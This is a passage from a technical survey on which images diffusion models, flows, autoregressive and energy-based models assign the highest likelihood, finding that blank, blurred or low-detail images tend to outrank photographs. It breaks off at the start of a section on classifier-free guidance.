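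*Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that needs no retraining. During sampling, it rescales the scores of the noisy distributions to control what the paper calls a "local" temperature. It works with both random and deterministic samplers. The paper first tests the method on two-dimensional data, then applies it to image generation, pose estimation, depth prediction, robot manipulation and protein design.

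Depth prediction improved when the samples came from a sharper distribution than the model's own, but image generation improved when the distribution was slightly flatter. The word "local" matters because exact tempering also shifts probability between distant regions, as in the example with two stretches on a line, and that shift can determine which kind of image dominates. A method that only narrows the spread within each region could omit this shift, and its samples would then be less extreme than those from the exactly tempered density.

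### The pictures at low temperature

Most of the published pictures come from models from 2017 to 2021. The pictures vary, but none of the reports describes saturated colours or a texture that fills the image.

Sorkhei, Henter and Kjellström (2020), in *Full-Glow*, generated street scenes from maps that assign each pixel to a class such as road, sky or car. They found that samples from likelihood-based models looked dimmed, with muted colours especially at lower temperatures, which is close to the opposite of saturation. To measure quality, they ran the generated images through a network that labels the contents of real street photographs, and compared its labels with the original maps. Class overlap in the table is the percentage overlap between the labelled and correct areas, averaged over all classes.

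| Temperature | Pixels labelled correctly (%) | Class overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 43.4 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.7 | 82.1 | 30.0 |
| 0.8 | 83.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.9 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| 1.0 | 73.5 | 23.9 |

The labelling network got 96.0% of pixels right on real photographs, so images at temperature zero had lost most of what makes a street scene recognizable to it, even though the model was given the correct layout. But Full-Glow uses affine coupling layers, so the image at temperature zero is not necessarily the mode, even for that one layout.

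Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Informed Weighting Channel Normalizing Flow*, took a flow trained on celebrity faces and multiplied a noise code by factors between 0.5 and 1, which moves it towards the centre of the noise. At factors of 0.8 and above, the pictures were realistic and kept the details of the face. Below 0.8, the background and the hair gradually became empty. This is a single illustration without likelihoods, so it doesn't show whether the emptier pictures are more likely.

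SRFlow, Lugmayr and colleagues' flow, enlarges small photographs and fills in the missing detail. At temperature zero its pictures were blurry, but they scored about as well on pixel-by-pixel accuracy as those from a network trained only to minimize pixel errors. Such scores favour the average of all the plausible sharp pictures, which is blurry. The output at temperature zero may therefore be closer to the mean of the distribution than to its mode. SRFlow also has affine coupling layers, so its density need not be highest at the centre of the noise.

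Dahl and colleagues used an autoregressive model to enlarge pictures from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 pixels. Greedy decoding gave overly smooth images with horizontal and vertical line artefacts. Samples at T = 1 looked more plausible but contained unwanted fine detail, and they preferred temperatures between 0.8 and 0.9. They showed people a real photograph and a generated one, and asked which came from a camera. For bedrooms, people chose the generated image 17.7% of the time at T = 1 and 27.9% at T = 0.8. For faces, the rate fell slightly, from 11.0% to 10.2%.

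Several of these models work best at temperatures a little below 1. Kingma and Dhariwal suggest that their samples may look noisy at the highest temperatures because the model overestimates how varied the data are, and Sorkhei and colleagues give a similar explanation. If so, lowering the temperature slightly can remove noise that the real images never had. Better pictures at 0.8 therefore do not rule out much worse pictures at zero.

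Newer models do not settle the question either. In Lee and colleagues' energy-based model, the cap on the representation kept the low-temperature chains away from extreme values. Xu and colleagues preferred a slightly flatter distribution, which suggests that noisy samples are no longer the main weakness of image generators.

### What a low-temperature sample can prove

For a constant-volume flow with Gaussian noise, the image sampled at temperature zero is provably the global mode. The proof applies only to that model. An affine flow trained on the same photographs has a different density and could have a very different mode.

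In the other families, a low-temperature sample is much better evidence once someone computes its likelihood. Dahl and colleagues did this for their face model, printing under each enlarged face its negative log-probability given the small input picture. Greedy decoding and bicubic upsampling, a standard formula that interpolates smoothly between pixels, had the lowest values. The model also assigned high likelihood to the smooth output of a network trained to minimize squared error. All three kinds of image looked worse than the model's ordinary samples.

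The global mode must be at least as likely as any scored image, so this comparison gives a lower limit on the mode's density or probability. If a blurred face scores higher than a real photograph, the photograph cannot be the mode, but the blurred face may not be the mode either. Bicubic upsampling does not use the model, yet its output was among the most likely images, which suggests that lowering the temperature is not the only way to find such images and may not be the best. Dahl and colleagues' result also applies to faces that must fit a given small picture, and the most likely image could be different without that constraint.

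A low-temperature sample is a local mode only if no small change to it raises the density. For an autoregressive model, a first test is to change one pixel at a time and recompute the probability of the whole image, including the effect on all later pixels. For a model with a continuous density, one can follow the gradient of the log-density uphill from the sample. If the image changes substantially along the way, the sample was not a mode. For diffusion models, researchers have since built samplers that aim for high density directly instead of lowering a temperature.

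## Which images do diffusion models rate highest?

The highest-likelihood images found so far in diffusion models are blank, cartoon-like or blurred. The main evidence is in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, where Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler designed to produce high-density images and then computed the likelihood of the results. So they did not have to assume, as Du and Mordatch did with Glow, that an unusual sampling setting reveals the mode. In later work on real photographs, plain pictures also tended to have high likelihood and densely textured ones low likelihood.

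### The high-density sampler

Karczewski and colleagues run a sampler as usual down to a chosen noise level t, which leaves a partly noisy image x_t. From there they follow the random sampler's drift towards cleaner images but leave out the fresh noise:

dy/ds = f(s) y − g(s)² ∇log p_s(y), from s = t down to 0

Here p_s is the density of images at noise level s, and f and g are fixed functions that describe how the original process rescales images and adds noise to them. From level t onwards, this is noise scaling at temperature zero. With a higher t, the noiseless phase determines more of the image.

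Many clean images could have produced a given x_t. The model gives each of them a density p(x₀ | x_t), called the denoising distribution, and the sampler aims for its mode. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x₀ | x_t) = log p(x_t | x₀) + log p(x₀) − log p(x_t)

The last term is the same for every clean image, so the mode balances how likely the clean image is in itself against how likely it is to become x_t when noise is added. At the highest noise level, x_t carries almost no information about the clean image, so the mode of the denoising distribution is close to the model's global mode.

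Karczewski and colleagues derived an equation that follows this mode exactly as the noise decreases. It contains one more term than the equation above:

−½ g(s)² A⁻¹ ∇Δ log p_s(y)

Δ log p_s is the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density with respect to each pixel value, and A is a matrix built from all the second derivatives. If the data are Gaussian, log p_s is quadratic, so its second derivatives are constant and the gradient of their sum is zero. The extra term then disappears, and the noiseless drift leads to the mode, apart from a tiny error due to the noise that remains at the end. The sampler is an approximation for photographs because they are not Gaussian.

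Keeping the extra term would be impractical. Karczewski and colleagues estimate that each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as one evaluation of the network for CIFAR-10, and about 400,000 times as much for 256 by 256 pixel images. The exact equation also assumes the mode moves smoothly as the noise decreases. In the paper's one-dimensional counterexample, a mixture of three bell curves, the mode suddenly jumps from about −1.8 to 0.9.

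A single Gaussian value shows what the sampler does. Suppose clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 3, and x_t is 2. The clean values that could have produced x_t have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.87, so about two thirds of random samples fall between −0.4 and 1.4. The high-density sampler always ends at 0.5. For clean values with variance v and noise with variance n, it ends at

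x_t × v / (v + n)

If images behaved this way, starting from very heavy noise would always produce something close to the average training image, which has few visible features. Starting from light noise would preserve the overall layout, which varies a lot between photographs, but remove much of the fine detail, which varies less. The sampler may therefore tend to produce blank and blurred pictures regardless of the model's density, and only the computed likelihoods can show that such pictures are more likely.

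### Blank images, cartoons and blur

Karczewski and colleagues first tested the sampler on CIFAR-10. At each of several noise levels, they compared the high-density image with 512 regular samples that started from the same x_t. None of the regular samples had a higher density under the denoising distribution.

They also computed the likelihood of finished images without reference to x_t, using the probability-flow equation for every image. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension. The percentages show the starting level t as a share of the full noising time, and can't be compared between rows because the models add noise at different rates.

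| Training images | Regular samples | High-density, lower t | High-density, higher t |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4.17 | 2.65 (30%) | 0.24 (70%) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.10 (1.25%) | −2.74 (5%) |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 (30%) | −2.58 (50%) |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 (30%) | −0.66 (50%) |

The figures can be negative because they are based on densities rather than probabilities. For faces, the gap between regular samples and those started at 30% is about 5 bits per dimension. Each image has 196,608 pixel values, so the high-density images are more likely by a factor of 2 to the power of about 987,000.

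High values of t gave blank images, moderate values gave cartoon-like drawings, and low values gave blurred pictures. Karczewski and colleagues report that the training sets contained no cartoons, but ImageNet has a class for comic books, so the claim is safest for the face and church datasets. For those two datasets, the blurred images from lower t had higher likelihoods than the cartoons.

That order is a sign that the sampler falls short of the mode. A noisier x_t restricts the clean image less, so an exact method should find more likely images as t rises. This happened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on faces or churches. The cartoon faces are probably well below the highest density reachable from their starting points.

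Another possible problem is that an image could be likely under the random sampler but not under the probability-flow equation, or the reverse. To compare them, Karczewski and colleagues derived a way to track an image's log-density while the random sampler generates it. The method needs only the score and the random noise at each step, so it adds almost no computation. With an imperfect network, the estimate is too high on average and the usual lower bound is too low, so the average error of each is at most the average gap between them.

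The new estimate ranks ordinary samples in almost the same order as the density under the probability-flow equation. On 512 images generated from each of two CIFAR-10 models, one trained for likelihood and one for sample quality, the correlations between the two measures were 0.996 and 0.999. The measures may not agree as closely on cartoons and blank images, which lie far from the networks' training images.

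The effect also appears in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which runs its diffusion process on compressed codes that a separate network decodes into pictures. Karczewski and colleagues began every prompt with "A photo of" to encourage realistic output, yet the high-density sampler still produced cartoon-like or blurred pictures, depending on t. The density here is that of the compressed code, so the result does not show that the decoded pictures are likely arrangements of pixels.

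### Editing a photograph to make it more likely

Karczewski and colleagues also tested the effect of blur without the high-density sampler. They blurred test photographs from FFHQ, the collection of faces, and computed the likelihood of 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, including no blur. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more, so a quirk of the sampler cannot explain why blurred faces score so highly.

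They then saved all 1,344 images as PNG files, which are compressed without loss, and used file size as a measure of information content. Larger files had lower likelihoods, with a correlation strength of 97%. But six in seven of these images were blurred copies. Heavy blur greatly changes both file size and likelihood, and the wider range of values tends to strengthen a correlation, so the figure for unedited photographs alone could be much lower.

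*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) reports a somewhat weaker relationship for EDM2, a diffusion model that works on compressed codes of 512 by 512 pixel ImageNet pictures. The correlation between negative log-density and PNG size reached at most 84%, and was strongest for the density of moderately noisy codes rather than clean ones. The model and the measurement both differ, so the drop from 97% can't be attributed to the blurred copies, but the link between likelihood and simplicity clearly isn't confined to one dataset of faces.

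Greying out part of an image can also raise its likelihood, without making the picture look natural or smooth. In *D-Flow*, Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) set a square in the middle of an ImageNet test image to zero, which produces a grey patch. They scored both versions with a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model that also turns noise into images along a deterministic path. The damaged version had the higher likelihood, at 1.84 bits per dimension compared with 2.02 for the original (lower means more likely).

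At 128 by 128 pixels, this small difference makes the damaged picture more likely by a factor of 2 to the power of about 8,800. The patch removes all detail inside the square, and the picture is rated higher even though the patch adds four hard edges that no ordinary photograph would have there. Ben-Hamu and colleagues used the example to explain why rewarding high likelihood may be a poor way to keep generated images realistic. They show only one image, so the example doesn't show how often a patch has this effect.

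### Controlling the density of ordinary samples

Blank images and cartoons are extreme cases, and the same relationship might not hold among realistic images. Karczewski and colleagues (2025) examine realistic images by making smaller changes to a sample's density.

They started with a method that Song and colleagues had already used: multiply the starting noise by a factor below one, then generate the image with the probability-flow equation. The picture keeps its subject but loses detail. As when one lowers the temperature of a normalizing flow this way, the image need not become more likely. Karczewski and colleagues call the condition under which it does score alignment:

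∇log p₀(x₀) · J ∇log p_T(x_T) ≥ 0

where x_T is the starting noise, x₀ is the resulting image, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the noise. For Gaussian noise, ∇log p_T(x_T) points towards the centre, and J turns this small movement of the noise into the corresponding change in the image. The condition therefore means that shrinking the noise slightly does not lower the image's density.

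The condition fails in the earlier one-dimensional flow x = exp(z) whenever z is between −1 and 0, which covers 34% of samples. But Karczewski and colleagues found that it held for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those they tested in EDM2. This is good evidence that lowering the temperature moves a diffusion model's samples toward higher density. However, the finding concerns small changes to ordinary starting noise. It does not show that the density keeps rising until the noise is zero, let alone that the image at zero noise is the mode.

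Shrinking the noise also gives no control over how likely the image becomes. For this purpose they developed density guidance, which changes the velocity u of the probability-flow equation to

u + [(div u + b) / ‖∇log p_t‖²] ∇log p_t

where b is the rate at which the log-density should change. Of all the velocities that produce this rate, this is the one closest to the original. Setting b to −div u makes the correction zero and restores ordinary sampling.

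If the rate is too large, the image enters regions where the network's predictions are inaccurate, and the result is nonsense. One solution is to keep the image at the same quantile of log-density throughout. To generate an image more likely than 99% of samples, one chooses b so that the image is at the 99th percentile at every noise level. These percentiles must first be estimated from ordinary samples, and they depend on the subject. For instance, the log-likelihoods of generated foxes and generated whistles have clearly different distributions.

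Karczewski and colleagues found that, with the same starting noise and the same prompt or class, higher-density images from both Stable Diffusion and EDM2 were smoother and had less texture and detail than lower-density ones. They also extended the method to random sampling, where they could still control the log-density while adding noise at different stages to change either the composition or the fine detail. These results contradict the idea that likely images are textured, and they come from realistic pictures, where the network is most reliable.

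### The most and least likely photographs

Guth and colleagues ranked existing photographs using an energy function they trained on ImageNet pictures at 64 by 64 pixels. Photographs with little detail had the highest probabilities, and densely textured ones had the lowest. Increasing an image's dynamic range, the spread between its dark and light values, lowered its log-probability, while changing its brightness had relatively little effect.

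To test whether this ranking depends on the choice of training photographs, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on sets with no photographs in common. The two networks assigned nearly identical probabilities to each image, though the ranking could still reflect features that both share, such as their architecture.

Guth and colleagues found that log-probability varies widely between photographs and follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve best known from the statistics of extreme events. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, by contrast, nearly all samples have almost the same log-density.

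Karczewski and colleagues scored regular 64 by 64 samples in their 2024 paper. The log-densities of these samples had a standard deviation of 0.81 bits per dimension, compared with about 0.009 for a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions. Two samples one standard deviation apart differ in density by a factor of 2 to the power of about 10,000, although both are ordinary outputs of the model.

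*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, a more recent paper, reports mostly similar results. Its most probable images show single objects on plain backgrounds, and its least probable images are densely textured. Greyscale photographs form a separate peak at higher probability than colour photographs. These results support Guth and colleagues' ranking but are not an independent replication, because the newer model extends their method and two of them are among the paper's four authors.

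In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026) describe the high-density images under their ImageNet model as sharper and the low-density ones as blurrier. This seems to conflict with the blur experiments, but the two findings may be compatible, because the blur experiments compare versions of one photograph while a ranking compares different photographs. A sharp picture of a bird against the sky can contain less detail than a slightly blurry picture of a forest. Blurring the ranked images step by step and scoring each version with the same model would test this explanation.

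The same paper also cautions that a network can learn the gradient of the log-density accurately around two separate groups of images and still get their relative densities wrong, because few training examples lie between the groups. Yu and colleagues argue that training on several noise levels, as diffusion models do, does not fully solve this problem. Comparing the likelihoods of a cartoon and a photograph could therefore be less reliable than comparing those of a photograph and a slightly blurred copy. Guth and colleagues' training method addresses this problem directly, so it is reassuring that their ranking also favours simple images.

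### Are likely images saturated and textured after all?

The results for diffusion models contradict Du and Mordatch's claim about texture. In Guth and colleagues' ranking of photographs and Karczewski and colleagues' controlled sampling, dense texture lowers likelihood and removing detail raises it.

The evidence on saturation is less direct. Greyscale photographs, which have no colour saturation, get high probability, and this is evidence against a preference for vivid colours. The effect of dynamic range suggests that pictures combining pure black with pure white are less likely. But brightness alone matters little, so a blank white image could be very likely even though every pixel value is at its limit. Karczewski and colleagues did not measure the colours of their cartoons, which could be more or less vivid than those of photographs.

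In both kinds of model, though, images that look wrong to a person can have higher likelihood than realistic ones. The single central objects that remained after Du and Mordatch's long sampling runs also resemble the most probable ImageNet pictures in the 2026 work.

The conflict over texture may come from how energy-based models are trained, which Nijkamp and colleagues showed can leave oversaturated images with far too low an energy. It may also come from the high-density sampler, which starts from a partly noisy picture with a plausible layout and relies on a network trained to restore photographs. The sampler might therefore never reach a saturated texture, even one with a higher density. Rankings of photographs cannot reveal such an image either. A simple test would be to compute the likelihood of an energy-based model's saturated images under a diffusion model, but none of these papers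 reports doing this.

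## Why would a simple or saturated picture outrank a photograph?

Simple pictures outrank photographs mainly because their pixels are easy to predict. Many image models get most of their likelihood from predicting each pixel from those around it, and a blank area is the easiest case. This accounts well for blank, blurred and cartoon-like images, but saturated images are harder to explain. They may score highly because many pixel values in photographs lie exactly at 0 or 255, or because training does not fully constrain the likelihood a model assigns to images it never sees.

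### Predictable pixels are cheap

Bits per dimension are in effect a code length, so the most likely image is also the one with the shortest code.

Suppose a model predicts each pixel value from its neighbour, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is σ grey levels. A value that misses its prediction by d levels then costs

log₂(σ√(2π)) + (d² / 2σ²) log₂ e bits

If σ is 8 and the actual prediction errors are that large on average, a typical pixel takes 5.05 bits. In a flat area, every pixel equals its neighbour, so d is 0 and each pixel takes 4.33 bits. A better model also detects flat areas and uses a smaller σ there. With σ at 1, a flat pixel takes only 1.33 bits.

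For a 32 by 32 colour image with 3,072 values, the typical picture then costs about 15,500 bits and the flat one about 4,100. The flat image is more likely by a factor of 2 to the power of about 11,400. Most of that advantage comes from the narrower error, since with σ fixed at 8 the gap would be about 2,200 bits. (Real networks predict more accurately than this. PixelCNN++'s average of 2.92 bits on CIFAR-10 is what a constant error of about 1.8 levels would give.)

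In this example the model encodes the absolute colour only at the first pixel and encodes differences after that. Even if pure red were a million times rarer than mid-grey as a first colour, an all-red image would take only about 20 bits more to encode than an all-grey one, or less than 0.01 bits per value. Flat areas of extreme colour could therefore be very likely even if the model gives saturated colours no extra probability.

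Measurements on PixelCNN++ support the link between flatness and likelihood, but suggest that colour can matter much more. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10. It predicted the pixels of SVHN house numbers with smaller errors and narrower distributions than those of CIFAR-10 photographs. But its log-likelihoods for images of a single flat colour ranged from about −20,000 to 0, depending on the colour.

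If these log-likelihoods use natural logarithms, as is usual, PixelCNN++'s published average for CIFAR-10 corresponds to about −6,200 per image, so some flat images scored far below ordinary photographs. A model that treated all images as equally likely would give each one about −17,000, which is higher than the lowest flat-image scores.

Small errors that recur at every pixel could produce such low scores. A network that has rarely seen a large area of some colour may keep predicting a slight return to more common colours. In the Gaussian example with σ at 1, a value three levels away from the prediction takes 7.8 bits to encode, and a flat image would need that many bits at every pixel. Umapathi and colleagues do not test this explanation. Their network also had 64 filters per layer instead of the original 192, and other PixelCNN++ models have rated flat colours more consistently. In *Input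 Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found that nearly all flat images outranked CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Local prediction in flows

A normalizing flow does not predict pixels one by one, but its coupling layers can have a similar effect. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied mainly RealNVP, an earlier flow that uses affine coupling layers. With a for the part of the image that such a layer leaves unchanged and b for the rest, the layer computes

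b → (b + t(a)) × exp(s(a))

Here t is the shift and s is the logarithm of the scaling factor. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the volume term, so training favours a large s. But unless b + t(a) is close to zero, a large s also moves the output away from the centre of the noise, which lowers the density. The likelihood is therefore high when −t(a) predicts b accurately.

The match with the coding example is exact if the layer's output goes straight to standard Gaussian noise. The log-density of each value in b is then

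s − ½ (b + t)² exp(2s) − ½ log 2π

which describes a Gaussian centred on −t with standard deviation exp(−s). In a flow with many layers the match is looser, because later layers transform the values again.

Kirichenko and colleagues displayed s and t for individual images to see what the layers had learned. In RealNVP's checkerboard arrangement, every pixel to be predicted has visible neighbours. A flow trained only on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well. The values of s were especially large in the background and in large patches of one colour, where the flow could predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black.

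Kirichenko and colleagues then built a flow whose layers predict one half of the image from the other, so that neighbouring pixels help little. The first layer predicted poorly, but the next two were almost perfect, even for digits. They conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. This method doesn't depend on anything specific to clothing, and they expect it to be easier for images with large uniform patches.

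The researchers limited how much information the networks inside the layers could pass on, to interfere with both kinds of prediction. In the model trained on clothing, this lowered the likelihood of digits but left that of clothing unchanged. This is stronger evidence than the pictures of s and t because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. The effect was weaker in a model trained on celebrity faces, which still assigned slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces.

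In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how much of Glow's likelihood depends on local detail. They computed the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, then scored each image by how common its differences were. This score ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images much as Glow did, with a rank correlation above 0.83. Likelihoods from small Glow models trained on 8 by 8 pixel patches matched the full model's even more closely, with a correlation above 0.95.

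They also used the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, to make hybrids that took the strength of each wave from one image and its position from another. The hybrids looked more like the images that supplied the positions, but their likelihoods had a correlation below 0.05 with the likelihoods of those images and above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the strengths. The arrangement that makes an object recognizable therefore had little effect on the ranking.

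Their most direct evidence about what likely images look like comes from an optimization experiment. Their Glow divides its noise code into three parts, and the last mostly determines the global content. They held that part fixed and adjusted the other two by gradient ascent to raise the image's density. The global shape remained visible, but the fine structure blurred away. Unlike lowering the temperature, this procedure follows the full density, including the volume change. It cannot find the global mode because part of the code is fixed. Still, if Glow assigned much higher density to textured images, fine texture should have appeared, and it did not.

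Autoregressive models also rely on local detail. *PixelCNN++* tests networks that use only a small area near the pixel they predict. The best of them used an area extending 15 pixels across and 8 rows up, and scored 3.03 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.92 for the full model. Samples from the restricted networks lacked global structure, but the difference in score is about 340 bits per image, much less than the thousands of bits that separate flat and detailed images in the coding example.

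Umapathi and colleagues compared how much different model families rely on neighbouring pixels. They replaced each pixel's 3 by 3 neighbourhood with random values and measured how much the likelihood fell. It fell most for PixelCNN++, less for Glow and least for a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and decodes that code into a distribution for each pixel. An explanation based on neighbouring pixels is therefore strongest for autoregressive models and weakest for VAEs.

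These experiments do not apply directly to diffusion models, which have no coupling layers or pixel order. But Karczewski and colleagues found that blurring an image raises its likelihood under a diffusion model too, as we would expect if detail lowers likelihood in any model that fits photographs well.

### Pixels at the ends of the range

When part of a scene is too bright for a camera, the camera records the highest value, 255, and loses any variation above that level. This is called clipping, and it can also happen at 0. *PixelCNN++* shows that 255 is much more frequent in CIFAR-10 than the values just below it. A clipped area is perfectly flat, whereas a grey area usually contains some noise. A model could therefore learn to predict 255 next to 255 with more confidence than 128 next to 128.

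PixelCNN++ also has an output rule that gives extra probability to the extreme pixel values, 0 and 255. It predicts a continuous intensity and rounds it to the nearest allowed value. Any value in between receives the probability that the intensity falls within half a level of it, but 0 receives all the probability below 0.5 and 255 receives all the probability above 254.5.

If a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8 levels replaces PixelCNN++'s mixture of logistic curves, a correctly predicted grey pixel takes 4.33 bits to encode. A white pixel takes 0.93 bits if the prediction is centred on 255, because the part of the distribution above 255, about half of it, counts towards white. The formula also allows the centre to lie outside the pixel range, and with a centre at 271 the white pixel takes only 0.03 bits. White's advantage in bits shrinks as the predictions sharpen. With a standard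 deviation of 1 level and both predictions centred on the correct value, grey takes 1.39 bits and white 0.53.

In a colour image, this rule would most favour the eight colours whose channels are all at 0 or 255: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. All except black and white are as vivid as a screen can show, so the rule could help explain saturated images. But it would favour black and white just as much, so it is not a preference for vivid colours.

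The closest experimental evidence comes from VAEs. Chauhan, U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, scored uniform images from black through grey to white. Likelihood followed a U-shaped curve, higher for black and white than for mid-grey. For one of their decoders, this is a result of the continuous Bernoulli distribution used to model each pixel. Its density cannot exceed 1 at mid-grey but can grow without limit at pure black or white, so even a perfect reconstruction scores higher at those extremes.

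More surprisingly, the curve was also U-shaped for a decoder that assigns a separate probability to each of the 256 values and has no built-in preference among them. Chauhan and colleagues trained this decoder on celebrity faces and found that it concentrated its probability on the correct value near black and white but spread it over several values near mid-grey. This fits the idea that models can predict extreme values more confidently, but the experiment does not show that clipping in the training photographs causes this.

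High contrast raised the likelihood with the continuous Bernoulli decoder and lowered it with the 256-value decoder. The choice of output distribution can therefore reverse the effect of contrast, even within one model family.

Chauhan and colleagues tested grey levels rather than vivid colours in these experiments, so it is still a hypothesis that clipped pixels raise the likelihood of saturated images. Flat black backgrounds score well under Glow, but they are both simple and clipped, so they don't show which property is responsible. A better test would compare a flat red image at (255, 0, 0) with one at (250, 5, 5). The two look almost the same, so a much higher likelihood for the first would suggest that the pixel limits matter rather than the colour.

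Clipping may have less effect in flows, which lack PixelCNN++'s rounding rule. After dequantization, clipped white pixels lie between 255 and 256, and a flow would have to learn a sharp rise in density there. *PixelCNN++* notes that continuous distributions have difficulty representing this peak.

### Images that training never sees

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training does little to restrict the density away from the training images. For any density with an upper limit, any finite training set, any finite list of other images and any number c, however large, there is another density that has the same value at every training image and is at least c at every image on the list.

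The proof constructs such a density. It leaves the original density unchanged in balls around the training images, small enough to contain at most half the probability. It then moves the rest of the probability to a region of volume 1/(2c) around the listed images. That region contains at least half the probability, so the density there is at least c.

This construction gives zero density to everything else, including almost every new photograph, so a single test on unseen photographs would reveal the problem. A milder version that keeps 99% of the original model and spreads the other 1% over a very small region around the chosen images would pass the test. The density in that region can still be made arbitrarily high, and the log-likelihood of every other image falls by at most 0.015 bits in total.

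The same argument works for a discrete model, where a probability cannot exceed one. If a model gives a single odd image 1% of the probability, that image takes 6.6 bits to encode, while an average CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 9,000 bits under PixelCNN++. A model can therefore have an excellent average score on test photographs with almost any image as its most likely one.

This freedom explains how a model can have an odd mode, but not why so many models assign high density to simple images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow models separately on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two other sets of small images, and found that the models ranked images in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. If chance alone determined the density of unfamiliar images, models trained on different photographs would rank them differently.

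The architecture appears to be a large part of the reason. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks inside Glow, which detect local patterns, with fully connected ones, a model trained on clothing no longer tended to give digits higher likelihood. The AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81, although the fit to clothing became much worse, from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that a convolutional flow can give low likelihood to another dataset if it is explicitly trained to do so. Flows can therefore separate the datasets, but ordinary training does not lead them to.

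Energy-based models have the same freedom, but Nijkamp and colleagues found that with short training chains it led to oversaturated images instead of simple ones.

### When can a texture be likely?

Most textures should take many bits to encode. If the predictions for a busy texture's pixels are off by about 30 levels on average, a model with a fixed error estimate of 8 needs 14.5 bits per pixel. Even a model that recognizes the texture and widens its error estimate to 30 needs 6.95 bits per pixel, compared with 5.05 for the typical pixel of the photograph. A model that predicts pixels well should therefore rank such a texture below the photograph.

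A low-contrast texture, such as a faint weave or fine grain, could outrank a photograph for nearly the same reason as a blank wall. If the model's predictions are off by only 2 levels, each pixel takes 4.37 bits to encode when σ is 8 and 3.05 when σ is 2.

Shrinking a picture of a texture can make its pixels easier or harder to predict. Averaging removes details smaller than the new pixels, which lowers the contrast, so a shrunken picture of gravel might become almost uniform. If neighbouring pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 30 levels, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 reduces it to 7.5. But shrinking moves coarser features closer together, which makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and a picture of bricks might become harder to predict as a result.

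A regular pattern should also take few bits to encode in principle, because each copy can be predicted from the last, but only if the model has learned to use the repetition. Umapathi and colleagues tested this with images that repeat a fixed sequence of random colours, from a two-colour checkerboard to sequences of 50 colours. The images' PNG file sizes varied by a factor of about 100, but PixelCNN++ gave them all similar likelihoods. The network had learned from photographs, where exact repetition is rare, and apparently made little use of it. The colours were random and often very different from each other, so a regular pattern with faint contrast could still get a high likelihood.

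A model with a defective energy function could still have a strongly textured mode, for example if its energy falls with every copy of some pattern. Such a model would compress images very inefficiently, because it would assign its shortest codes to images that never occur.

An image can therefore be both smooth and saturated, as a flat red image is. But strong texture conflicts with the evidence from most model families, and Schirrmeister and colleagues' optimized images count against Du and Mordatch's extension of the claim to Glow. The table gives the best-supported cause for each family, although for autoregressive and diffusion models the evidence concerns likelihood in general more than the particular images listed.

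| Model family | Reported high-density images | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based, trained with short sampling chains | Saturated and textured (Du and Mordatch); oversaturated (Nijkamp and colleagues) | Training chains that do not converge |
| Energy-based, trained on noisy images | Photographs with little detail (Guth and colleagues) | Predictable pixels |
| Normalizing flow | Flat colours (Serrà and colleagues); smooth, blurred shapes (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | Prediction from local pixel correlations |
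| Autoregressive | Flat colours (Serrà and colleagues), though not every colour (Umapathi and colleagues); smooth enlarged faces (Dahl and colleagues) | Prediction from nearby pixels, possibly helped by clipped values |
| Diffusion | Blank, cartoon-like or blurred (Karczewski and colleagues) | Little detail to encode, possibly exaggerated by the sampler |
| Variational autoencoder | Uniform black or white above mid-grey (Chauhan and colleagues) | The decoder's output distribution |

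## Is the oversaturated look of guided image generators the same effect?

The vivid, high-contrast look of many AI-generated pictures seems to be mostly a different effect. Text-to-image systems usually strengthen the influence of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates colour and contrast when it is strong. In simple cases that researchers can solve exactly, guidance moves samples towards lower density. The most similar case to the images discussed so far is score distillation, which uses an image model to make 3D objects and does search for high density. Even there, guidance appears to cause most of the saturation.

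### What guidance strengthens

Researchers developed guidance as a substitute for low-temperature sampling, which Dhariwal and Nichol had found to blur the output of diffusion models. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to estimate the noise in an image both with a description c, such as a class label or prompt, and without it. At each sampling step they combine the two estimates:

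guided estimate = e(x_t) + w [e(x_t, c) − e(x_t)]

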